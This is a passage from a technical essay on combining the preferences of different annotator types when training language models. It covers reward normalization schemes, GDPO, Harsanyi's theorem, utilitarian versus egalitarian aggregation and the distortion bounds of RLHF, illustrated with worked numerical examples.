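Choosing a large C_0 to keep C_0 + V_k positive also brings the Nash rule close to the utilitarian rule. The Nash rule maximizes the weighted sum of log(C_0 + V_k). When C_0 is much larger than V_k, each log term is close to log C_0 + V_k/C_0, so maximizing the sum is nearly the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the V_k.

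The bound B limits how far apart two rewards can be, which stops a unanimous type's reward from growing without limit. The bound does not make the types' scales equal, since a type whose parameter vector is a tenth as long as another's still has a tenth of the influence in a sum. Zhong and colleagues assume the lengths are of the same order for all types. A developer could go further and set every length to exactly 1, but the length of a vector in a model's internal features has no obvious connection to how much annotators care.

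### Where to set the unit

Z-scores set both the zero point and the unit by subtracting a type's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang, Gui and colleagues cite earlier multi-objective work that uses them. Variance normalization skips the subtraction, which leads to the same choice under the utilitarian rule. If the types' rewards are uncorrelated across responses and equally weighted, dividing by the standard deviation makes each type account for an equal share of the variation in the total, so no type dominates the ranking merely because its rewards are more spread out.

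Z-score normalization assumes that all types care equally about the differences between typical responses. A type with rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for three responses gets the same z-scores as one with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the first type is in fact close to indifferent, normalization has magnified its preferences a hundredfold relative to the second's, and gaps that small may be only noise in the fit. Range normalization has the same weakness, because it gives every type a gap of exactly 1 between its worst and best candidates.

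If the developer computes the unit separately for each prompt, a type that cares a great deal about medical advice and very little about poetry has the same influence over both. A single unit for each type, averaged over all prompts, would preserve the difference in how much the type cares. Annotators' comparisons are enough to compute such a unit, provided the type's members answer with similar consistency across prompts, because the fit places the type's reward gaps on different prompts on one scale.

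Another convention makes each individual's utilities sum to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes this "unit-sum" assumption as standard in computational social choice, the study of voting and allocation by algorithms, and examines what could justify it when people's real utilities are not normalized. One reason not to use it for language models is that a type loses influence when the candidates include several wordings of its favorite answer. In the running example, the unit-sum rewards favor B under equal weights. If the candidates include three paraphrases of C, type 2's favorite, instead of one, type 2's total before normalization rises from 1.7 to 3.7, each of its normalized rewards shrinks, and A beats B by 0.31 to 0.28.

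### The axioms behind range normalization

Adding up range-normalized utilities is called relative utilitarianism, and unlike the other schemes it has a developed axiomatic defense. Dhillon and Mertens gave one in 1999. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the same rule with an argument closer to Arrow's theorem. They begin with three conditions. Society's preferences over lotteries must have the form of expected utility. If an option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, society must prefer it. Swapping preferences between individuals must not change society's preferences.

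These three conditions cannot all hold under two restrictions on the information a planner may use. The first is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the planner must ignore preferences about unavailable options. The second, which Arrow left implicit, is menu independence: removing options from the menu does not change how society ranks the rest. Peitler and Schlag relax one restriction at a time, and only slightly. They call an option comparable to a set of others if every individual is indifferent between it and some lottery over those others. Comparable options must still make no difference to how society ranks the others, but an option that someone considers better or worse than all the others may.

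Relaxing menu independence in this way leaves only one rule, the sum of utilities normalized over the menu. Relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives instead leaves only the sum normalized over every possible option, which is the Dhillon–Mertens rule. Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals.

The key step in the proof concerns options that are best for one individual and worst for everyone else, such as A and C in the running example. Since the conditions treat individuals alike, society must be indifferent between such options. With each type's rewards running from 0 to 1, A scores w_1 and C scores w_2, so the weights must be equal. Each type therefore gets the same weight if the theorem's "individuals" are types, or a weight equal to its size if they are annotators.

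Peitler and Schlag defend the use of unavailable options with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A planner who looked only at how the children rank x and y would side with the four. But if we also consider possible options in which one of the other children dies, one extra toy is a tiny part of what could be at stake for them. Range normalization over all possible options therefore gives the extra toy little weight.

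### A response nobody would choose

The same feature causes trouble when the set of options is arbitrary. In the running example with equal weights, B wins. Adding a response D that type 1 scores 0 and type 2 scores −9 leaves type 1's range at 0 to 1 but widens type 2's range to −9 to 1.

| Response | Type 1, normalized | Type 2 before D | Type 2 after D | Equal-weight score before D | Equal-weight score after D |
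|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.785 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding D moves the choice from B to A, although no type wants D and no type has changed its preferences among A, B and C. Type 2 hates D, so including it shrinks type 2's normalized preference for B over A from 0.7 to 0.07. Peitler and Schlag's axioms permit this reversal because no lottery over A, B and C is as bad for type 2 as D, which makes D not comparable to the others in their sense.

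Arrow noticed the problem in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). That paper proposes a measure that normalizes over only the Pareto frontier, so dominated options such as D have no effect. This only partly fixes the problem. A response that type 1 scores 1.01 and type 2 scores −9 would be efficient, because it is type 1's new favorite, and it would stretch type 2's range just as D does.

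Whether D should matter depends on why it was included. If it represents dangerous advice that would seriously harm type 2, then type 2's disagreement with type 1 over A and B in the toy example seems minor by comparison. But there may also be responses disastrous for type 1 that nobody thought to include. Adding a second response that type 1 scores −9 and type 2 scores 0 changes the choice back to B. Peitler and Schlag object to a related theory, in which the planner specifies the relevant outcomes, because a planner could justify nearly any decision by picking them selectively. A developer who samples candidate responses is in the same position, and anyone able to add responses that type 2 detests could reduce type 2's influence.

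Other schemes react to D as well:

- Subtracting the minimum raises type 2's rewards for A, B and C by 9. Type 1 then looks worse off under all three, and the egalitarian rule switches from B to A.
- Z-scores depend on how often the reference policy produces D. If it divides the rest of its probability equally among A, B and C, the equal-weight choice switches from B to A once D makes up about 0.4% of its responses.
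- Subtracting the reference average moves type 2's zero by only 0.01 if D makes up 0.1% of responses, but by 2.4 if it makes up a quarter.
- The log-partition shift with β = 0.5 moves type 2's zero by only 0.14 even when D makes up a quarter of responses, because the exponential gives very low rewards almost no weight.

Of these, the log-partition shift protects best against rare, terrible responses, but it does not set the scale. Range normalization also appears in bargaining theory, where equalizing normalized gains gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

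### Baselines and anchors

A reward gap translates directly into a probability of being preferred. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a baseline response for each prompt and compute σ(r(y) − r(baseline)), the probability that an annotator would prefer y to the baseline. They train on the logarithm of this probability. For harmlessness, the baseline is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so there they sample 64 responses from the model and use the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. They stress that the baseline is necessary because without it, any nonlinear transformation would depend on the unknown constant for each prompt.

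The transformation also changes how much a high score can compensate for a low one. Suppose one response beats the baseline 90% of the time on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum. With transformed rewards and a KL coefficient of 1, training favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, other things equal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues interpret the sum of the logarithms as the log-probability that a response is good in both respects, assuming that the two judgments are independent. The formula would work the same way for annotator types, although their rewards describe properties of a response.

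For types, the plain probability is appealing because, weighted by group size, it is the share of the population that would prefer the response to the baseline. With B as the baseline in the running example, A scores 0.55, B 0.50 and C 0.40. This replaces strength of preference with something close to a vote, and it limits the damage from a stretched scale. Multiplying type 2's rewards by 10 still puts B ahead of A, as it does with raw rewards, but C can never win, however far we stretch type 2's rewards. With raw rewards, C takes the lead at a factor of 8. Because σ is nearly linear for small gaps, a type whose members answer twice as consistently still has nearly twice the influence when gaps are small.

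An anchor is an item that every type has judged. With two anchors, the developer sets one to 0 and the other to 1 for all types and measures everything else against them. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform where volunteers judge online videos, gives an example of the problem anchors could address. If very rigorous people review a mathematics video and less demanding people review a video on another topic, the mathematics video may get the lower reliability score even if it is more reliable. Having both groups judge some of the same videos would help show how much of the gap comes from the reviewers.

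Anchors can also correct for differences in consistency. If two types with precisions of 2 and 0.5 both attach a utility gap of 1 to the anchors, their fitted anchor gaps will be 2 and 0.5, and dividing each type's rewards by its fitted gap puts both types on the same scale. This works only if the types value the anchors equally and judge them as carefully as everything else. The best anchors are pairs that all types see the same way for reasons unrelated to what they disagree about, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a factual question. The difference must not be too obvious, because the fitted gap has no finite value when choices are unanimous.

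### Normalization in multi-reward training

Developers also normalize rewards for practical reasons, and one such method spread quickly in 2026. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. GRPO converts each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then makes responses with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up, then normalize the total.

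Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalizing them loses information about how much better one response is than another. For example, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better response now succeeds on both rewards. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then normalizes across the whole batch to keep the size of the advantages stable when developers add more rewards.

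Their experiments combine rewards for correctness, format, length and bug-free code. Averaged over five runs on a tool-use benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO against 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time against 76.3%. When they trained a model of the same size to keep its mathematical reasoning short, accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and the share of overlong answers was 6.5% against 10.8%. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On coding tasks with three rewards, GDPO produced shorter answers and fewer bugs than GRPO, but pass rates were about the same.

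Other developers soon adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for models that search for information as they reason. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) combine a reward for agreement among a model's sampled answers with a reward for its confidence. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. Normalizing them separately fixed the imbalance, but the model still degenerated around step 240 without an additional penalty.

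*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) reports weaker results for GDPO. They trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 rewards per prompt and scored them on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, over five runs each. For the 14-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 0.207 at its best checkpoint and 0.042 at the end of training. GRPO with a weighted sum averaged 0.232 and 0.039. Their method, which replaces the average of the normalized rewards with a soft version of the minimum, averaged 0.254 and 0.217. They tuned it on the same kind of data, which may have raised its scores, but GDPO's score fell sharply late in training both at this size and at 7 billion parameters.

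*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) instead normalizes with fixed reference statistics, so that the scale does not drift as the policy changes.

All of this work aims at stable optimization. None of the rewards represents a group of people, and the methods were not designed to treat such groups fairly. If GDPO were applied to annotator types with two responses per group, normalization would discard everything except which response each type prefers. Suppose type 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0.6, and type 2 gives them 0 and 0.7. Normalization turns these into 0.71 and −0.71 for type 1, and −0.71 and 0.71 for type 2. Under equal weights these cancel, so training gets no signal from the pair, even though B has the higher sum of original rewards. With 80% of the weight on type 1, A wins, as it would in a simple vote. Larger groups of responses keep more information,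 but the unit still depends on which responses are in the group.

Type weights must be applied after normalization. Montero and colleagues point out that normalization cancels any positive weight applied to a reward beforehand, because the weight multiplies the reward, its mean and its standard deviation alike. A developer who multiplied type 1's reward by 0.8 and type 2's by 0.2 before running GDPO would in effect weight them equally. Even weights applied after normalization may have less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because length was much easier to improve than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Similarly, a type whose wishes are easy to satisfy could get most of what it wants whatever its weight.

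### Data that could measure intensity

Every scheme above fills a gap in the data with an assumption, so additional data might help. The simplest option is to ask annotators how much better one response is. Xu and colleagues distinguish "clearly better" from "slightly better" when training their reward model. Hoang and colleagues considered conventional rating scales but worried that contributors would overuse the extremes or mean different things by the same rating. They instead ask people to compare two videos by setting a slider between 0 and 100, with an optional confidence mark from 0 to 3, and also record response times.

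Unlike a binary choice, a slider gives separate information about strength of preference, indicated by its average position, and consistency, indicated by its scatter over similar comparisons. This could distinguish careful annotators with mild preferences from careless ones with strong preferences. As with any rating, one type may use more extreme slider positions than another for the same strength of preference, and anchors would also help here.

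A second kind of data a developer could record is the stakes of an answer, such as whether a bad one makes someone lose an hour, a month's rent or their health. These facts don't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale. They are more useful for practical advice than for disputes about tone or politics, where the answer may have no measurable effect. Someone still has to decide how an hour compares with a month's rent.

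The third kind is willingness to trade. Economists often measure intensity by what people would pay, but Peitler and Schlag show that the result depends on the unit of payment. Suppose Ann would pay 3 dollars for a concert ticket, Ben would pay only 50 cents, and we can give either a ticket to Ann or 2 dollars to Ben. In dollars, Ann's gift is worth 3 and Ben's is worth 2. In tickets, Ann's is worth 1 and Ben's is worth 4, so the ranking reverses although neither person's preferences have changed.

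Willingness to pay and range normalization can also rank options differently. In another of their examples, a seller can charge students 20 dollars and adults 35, or charge everyone 30. The single price raises consumers' total surplus (what they would have paid minus what they did pay) from 71,250 to 82,500 dollars. Range normalization measures each group's surplus as a fraction of what it would be at a price of zero. The single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' score only from 0.25 to 0.33. Separate prices therefore score higher overall if the groups are equally large, and the single price scores higher when students make up less than about 29% of consumers.

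Instead of paying money, annotators could give up influence on some prompts to gain it on others. A developer might give each annotator 100 points to spread over many prompts, with more points on a prompt giving the annotator more weight there. This would show which disagreements matter most to each type without favoring people who can afford to pay more. But giving everyone the same number of points assumes that everyone has the same total amount at stake across all the prompts, which is again a choice of unit.

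## The utilitarian rule: maximizing a weighted sum

The utilitarian rule selects the policy with the highest weighted sum of values, Σ w_k V_k(π). It is the easiest rule to train on, because a weighted sum of type rewards is itself a reward and can be used directly in the standard objective. Harsanyi's theorem is the main theoretical argument for it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) derived the weighted sum from two premises. The first is that society, like each individual, ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of a prospect's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The second is the ex-ante Pareto condition, which says that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, society must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher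 if it is better for someone. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains these premises with very little mathematics.

Their argument carries over to two annotator types. Let W(a, b) be society's score for an outcome that gives type 1 a reward of a and type 2 a reward of b, both between 0 and 1, and set W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0). In the other, heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b). Type 1 has an even chance of a in both, and type 2 has an even chance of b in both. Neither type prefers one toss to the other, so society can't either. Averaging over heads and tails then gives

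W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

Type 1 is also indifferent between a guaranteed reward of a and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If type 2 gets 0 either way, society must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a · W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to type 2, so W(a, b) = w_1·a + w_2·b, with w_1 = W(1, 0) and w_2 = W(0, 1).

The weight w_1 is therefore society's score for giving type 1 everything and type 2 nothing. The premises imply that it is positive but don't determine its size. Amartya Sen complained about this because, according to Mongin (1994), he wanted an argument for utilitarianism to fix the weights independently of the utility functions being added. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a suitable choice of units can eliminate the weights, leaving an unweighted sum.

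Sen and John Weymark also argued that the theorem concerns the numbers that represent people's choices under risk, and that these numbers need not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that "well-being" never had a precise quantitative meaning of its own. Annotator types raise a further problem, because annotators compare single responses rather than gambles over responses. Their comparisons therefore don't confirm that a type judges a policy by its average reward.

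Any rule other than a weighted sum violates one of the premises. If a developer applies the egalitarian rule to the values V_k, always answering A or always answering C leaves the worse-off type with 0, but tossing a coin between A and C gives both types 0.5 on average. The coin toss therefore ranks above two equally ranked options, which expected utility forbids. If the developer instead takes the lower reward for each response and then averages, the coin toss scores 0, while a response that gives both types 0.4 for certain scores 0.4. This ranking violates the Pareto condition because both types get more from the coin toss on average.

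Some philosophers and economists reject one of these premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to the expected-utility premise, which rests on the idea that tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people gets a prize can be better than simply giving it to one of them. Others keep the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for risky ones. However, Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions by no more than some margin, it stays within half that margin of a weighted sum.

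Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive the weighted sum from the data instead. They ask which ways of combining the type rewards for a response would rank responses identically under every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant qualifies, and they conclude that this excludes the max-min and Nash rules. The result depends on assuming that the same known function turns reward gaps into choices for every type, so that only the constant added to each type's rewards is unknown. If the types also differ in precision, even the weighted sum fails the test. The result also covers only formulas that use the rewards for the response being evaluated. A Nash rule that measures gains over a benchmark also uses the benchmark's rewards, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

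### The optimum is a geometric mean

With the KL penalty, the utilitarian optimum has the same form as the optimum for a single reward. Let R(y) = Σ w_k r_k(y) be the combined reward for a given prompt, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reference policy cancels and what remains is

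β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimum.

Training for type k alone would give π_k(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k. Raise each of these policies to the power of its type's weight and multiply them. Because the weights sum to 1, π_ref appears exactly once:

Π π_k(y)^(w_k) = π_ref(y) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(y)/β) / Π Z_k^(w_k).

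This is π* up to a constant. The utilitarian policy is the normalized geometric mean of the policies each type would get alone, which is very different from choosing one of those policies at random. The running example shows this with equal weights, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for type 1 alone | 98.2% | 1.8% | below 0.01% |
| Trained for type 2 alone | below 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
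| Coin toss between those two policies | 49.1% | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| Utilitarian policy | 15.4% | 69.1% | 15.4% |

The utilitarian policy gives B more than two thirds of the time, even though neither type's own policy gives it more than 5% of the time. This is because a geometric mean is low whenever one of its factors is close to zero. A's is low because type 2's policy almost never gives A, and C's is low because type 1's policy almost never gives C. B is unlikely under both policies, but not nearly as unlikely as A is under type 2's. The same algebra shows that π* minimizes the weighted average of the divergences KL(π ‖ π_k), whereas max-min training with the log-partition shift minimizes the largest of them.

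### How the weights move the policy

Without the KL penalty, a weighted sum always has a maximum at a corner of the attainable set. If type 1 has weight w and type 2 has 1 − w, then A scores w, B scores 0.7 − 0.1w and C scores 1 − w. C scores highest when w is below 1/3, B when w is between 1/3 and 7/11 (about 0.64), and A when w is above 7/11. If a developer raises type 1's weight from 0.63 to 0.65, the policy switches from always choosing B to always choosing A, and type 2's value drops from 0.7 to 0. An equally small error in the estimated group sizes would have the same effect. With the KL penalty, the policy changes gradually as the weight changes.

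| Weight on type 1 | Choice without penalty | A, B and C with β = 0.1 | Values to types 1 and 2 with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 86%, 14%, 0.2% | 0.94, 0.10 |
| 0.7 | A | 66%, 33%, 1% | 0.86, 0.24 |
| 0.6 | B | 38%, 57%, 5% | 0.72, 0.45 |
| 0.5 | B | 15%, 69%, 15% | 0.57, 0.64 |
| 0.3 | C | 1%, 42%, 57% | 0.26, 0.86 |

Any policy that maximizes the sum with positive weights is Pareto efficient, because a policy that helped one type and hurt none would have a higher sum. Conversely, every Pareto efficient policy maximizes the sum for some weights, though at the ends of the frontier one weight may have to be zero. This is because the attainable set is convex, so each point on its frontier has a straight line through it with the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. A developer can therefore trace the frontier by varying the weights. An efficient policy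 chosen by another rule is also optimal for some weights, but other policies may tie with it. In the example, the best randomized policy under the egalitarian rule, 91% B and 9% A, is optimal only when w is exactly 7/11, and at that weight every mixture of A and B is tied with it.

This relies on randomization. If the policy had to give one fixed answer and B's rewards were (0.4, 0.4), B would still be efficient among the three answers, since each of the others is worse for somebody. But B would score 0.4 under any weights, and the better of A and C always scores at least 0.5, so no utilitarian developer would pick B.

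### A pooled reward model computes something else

A pooled reward model might seem to apply the utilitarian rule with weights equal to group size. It instead fits the average of the types' choice probabilities, so disagreement between types distorts its rewards just as disagreement within a type does. For two responses, its reward gap g satisfies

σ(g) = Σ w_k σ(gap_k),

whereas the utilitarian gap is Σ w_k gap_k. The two are close when all the gaps are small, since σ is nearly straight around zero. In the running example A leads B by 0.18 in either calculation.

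The utilitarian rule and the pooled model can disagree when some annotators have strong preferences. Suppose that 80% of annotators belong to a type with a reward gap of 1 in favor of y1, and 20% to a type with a gap of 6 in favor of y2. The average gap is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the utilitarian rule chooses y2. But the majority picks y1 in 73% of its comparisons and the minority in 0.2%, so y1 wins 58.5% overall and the pooled model gives it a reward 0.34 higher than y2's. Even a much stronger minority preference would not change the pooled model's choice, because σ is already almost flat at a gap of 6.

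With more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks them by their Borda count, the share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives in the data. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two annotator types of equal size. One type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5. When the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, the second response has the highest pooled reward, but at 4% the first does. They also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

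In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large types rate short, medium and long summaries. All three give medium summaries 1. The first type gives long summaries 4 and short ones 0, the second does the reverse, and the third gives both 0. Short and long tie for the highest average at 4/3, but medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either, so the pooled method ranks it first. They call this "mediocrity promotion". The term is apt if summaries are judged by their average rating, but someone who cared most about the worst-off type would also prefer the medium summary.

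### How much average utility the standard methods can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how far standard training falls short of the utilitarian optimum in the worst case. As before, users have their own utilities between 0 and 1 and share a common precision, written γ here to distinguish it from the KL coefficient β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces with unlimited comparisons, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the utilitarian optimum.

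They compare RLHF with two alternatives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in their analysis it gives the same result as RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of every other permitted policy.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit |
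|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D = (γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ)) | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D², and at least about γ when γ is large | Can grow exponentially with γ |

If a user picks their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, γ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning would then always achieve at least 43% of the best possible average.

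A small example shows why no method can do better. Suppose 19% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With γ = 4.6, a wins half its comparisons against each other response, and the other responses win half their comparisons against one another. Unlabelled comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a from the rest, although a's average utility is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08.

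RLHF does worse under a KL limit because one set of rewards can't fit all the comparisons of a mixed population. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. The KL limit stops the policy from switching to c, so it must choose between a and b. Nearly everyone mildly prefers a to b, but a tiny group likes b so much that b does slightly better than a in comparisons with c. The rewards are fitted mostly to these comparisons, so b gets the higher reward. If the developer samples the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the loss can be unbounded for any γ.

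These are worst cases and don't predict the loss on ordinary data. The exponential bound also depends on comparison data that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They use the utilitarian standard, and describe high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population.

### What it takes to learn the average reward

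If unlabelled comparisons can't identify the utilitarian policy, a developer needs some information about the annotators who made them. Shirali and colleagues work out how much is enough for methods such as DPO. They prove that without any annotator information, it is impossible to learn even the ranking of responses by average reward. This holds for any continuous model of choice once there are at least two responses and two annotator types.

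A little information allows an approximation. It is enough to link pairs of comparisons made by the same person. How often one person's answers agree shows how much the reward gap varies across types, and this variance corrects most of the error from treating the average probability as the probability at the average gap:

average of σ(gap_k) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gaps.

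In a simulation with three annotator types, plain DPO favored a middle response that the true optimum did not. DPO with this correction favored the same responses as the optimum.

Exact learning is possible if a member of every type judges every pair of responses. Surprisingly, the developer should then keep only the pairs on which all types agree. With two equally large types and gaps a and b, the chance that both choose y1, given that they agree, is

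σ(a)σ(b) / (σ(a)σ(b) + σ(−a)σ(−b)) = σ(a + b).

Unanimous choices thus reveal the sum of the gaps, which is the quantity the utilitarian rule uses. But keeping only these choices wastes data. With gaps of 1 and −3, the types agree on only 29% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function of the kind they study that reliably finds the utilitarian policy must ignore every pair with a disagreement.

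They tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3-8B, using three simulated annotator types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on randomly assigned, unlabelled judgments agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous judgments agreed on 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The comparison doesn't count the extra answers needed to get unanimous judgments, because the simulation redrew the types' answers to each pair until they agreed.

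In practice, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the average, and running DPO on the relabeled comparisons. A developer who has already recovered the types can do this without discarding anything.

### When one type gets nothing

Maximizing a weighted sum can leave a minority with little or no reward, even when the sum is computed exactly. With weights equal to group size, the utilitarian policy in the running example always answers A, which gives type 2 a reward of 0, although B would give it 0.7.

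A utilitarian would reply that this objection counts the loss to type 2 and ignores the larger total loss to type 1. Out of every 100 people, switching from A to B takes 0.4 from each of 80 and gives 0.7 to each of 20, a loss of 32 against a gain of 14. The minority can still win on other prompts where it cares much more than the majority. If the choice on another prompt is between a gain of 0.1 for type 1 and a gain of 0.9 for type 2, the rule favors type 2, whose weighted gain is 0.18 against 0.08. This is a good answer for a minority with a few strong concerns, but a type that mildly disagrees with the majority about everything would lose every time.

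Utilitarians also appeal to diminishing returns. An extra hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximizing total utility favors sharing money fairly evenly, even without a separate concern for equality. This argument works only if the numbers in the sum reflect diminishing returns. Economists can build that into a utility function for money, but a fitted type reward only measures how reliably a type's members choose one response over another. Nothing in the fitting ensures that an increase from 0 to 0.1 does more good than one from 0.9 to 1.

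One compromise is to keep the sum but bend each reward first, so that gains count for less at the top and losses for more at the bottom. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take the idea from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how the benefit of consuming something falls as people get more of it. Their transformation has a threshold τ for an acceptable reward. With the settings they found best, it is

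f(r) = log(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and f(r) = 2(r − τ) below it.

In one experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters was trained on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward, with τ = 0. Another language model compared its answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. The judge called 55% of the harmlessness comparisons a tie, and the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52%, so it became safer with no measurable loss of helpfulness.

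Without the transformation's doubled penalty below the threshold, the model evaded questions and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. Without the logarithm above the threshold, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, so the logarithm mainly traded one quality for the other. The two rewards scored properties of a text rather than representing groups of people, so the experiment provides no evidence about how annotator types would fare.

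In the running example, with τ = 0.5 for both types and the 80/20 weights, the plain sum gives A 0.80 and B 0.62. The transformation narrows A's lead to 0.124 against 0.113, and tripling losses instead of doubling them puts B ahead, at 0.113 against 0.024. The developer can move as far from the plain sum as they like, but the result then depends, as the plain sum does not, on where each type's threshold lies, and comparisons provide no information about that.

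The transformation also breaks the Pareto condition, because it applies to each response before averaging. With the same threshold and doubled penalty, a coin toss between A and C gives both types an average reward of 0.5 but scores −0.30, while a response that guarantees both types 0.45 scores −0.10.

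## The egalitarian rule: raising the worst-off type

The egalitarian rule, or max-min, maximizes the lowest value to any type:

maximize over π: min_k V_k(π).

This formula doesn't include group sizes, so the worst-off type counts the same whether it has 2% of the annotators or 80%. The majority therefore can't outvote a minority that would otherwise get nothing.

In the running example, the best policy answers A with probability 1/11 and B otherwise, which gives both types a value of 7/11, or about 0.636. Raising that probability would lower type 2's value, and reducing it would lower type 1's. The rule maximizes the lowest value, which doesn't always make the values equal. If every response gave type 2 a reward of at least 2, the developer would answer A, and type 2 would have the higher value.

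### Ties and leximin

Many policies can tie under the max-min rule. Suppose a third type gets 0.2 from all three responses. No policy can raise the minimum above 0.2, so any policy that gives types 1 and 2 at least 0.2 each is optimal. That includes the even mixture of A and C, although B is better for both type 1 and type 2.

Leximin, short for lexicographic max-min, breaks such ties. The developer first maximizes the lowest value, then maximizes the second lowest among the policies that achieve this, and so on up to the highest. In the example with three types, this again gives the mixture of A and B. A leximin policy is always Pareto efficient, because a policy that helped one type and hurt none would rank higher under leximin. To find one, the developer can solve a series of max-min problems, each time fixing the values that can't rise any further.

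The KL penalty makes the problem with the third type worse. A uniform reference policy already gives the three types 0.53, 0.57 and 0.2. Since no policy can raise the third type's reward above 0.2 and any change incurs a penalty, the best policy under penalized max-min is the reference policy, and training does nothing for the other two types either. Leximin with a cap on the divergence, instead of a penalty, avoids this.

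### The weights that max-min sets for itself

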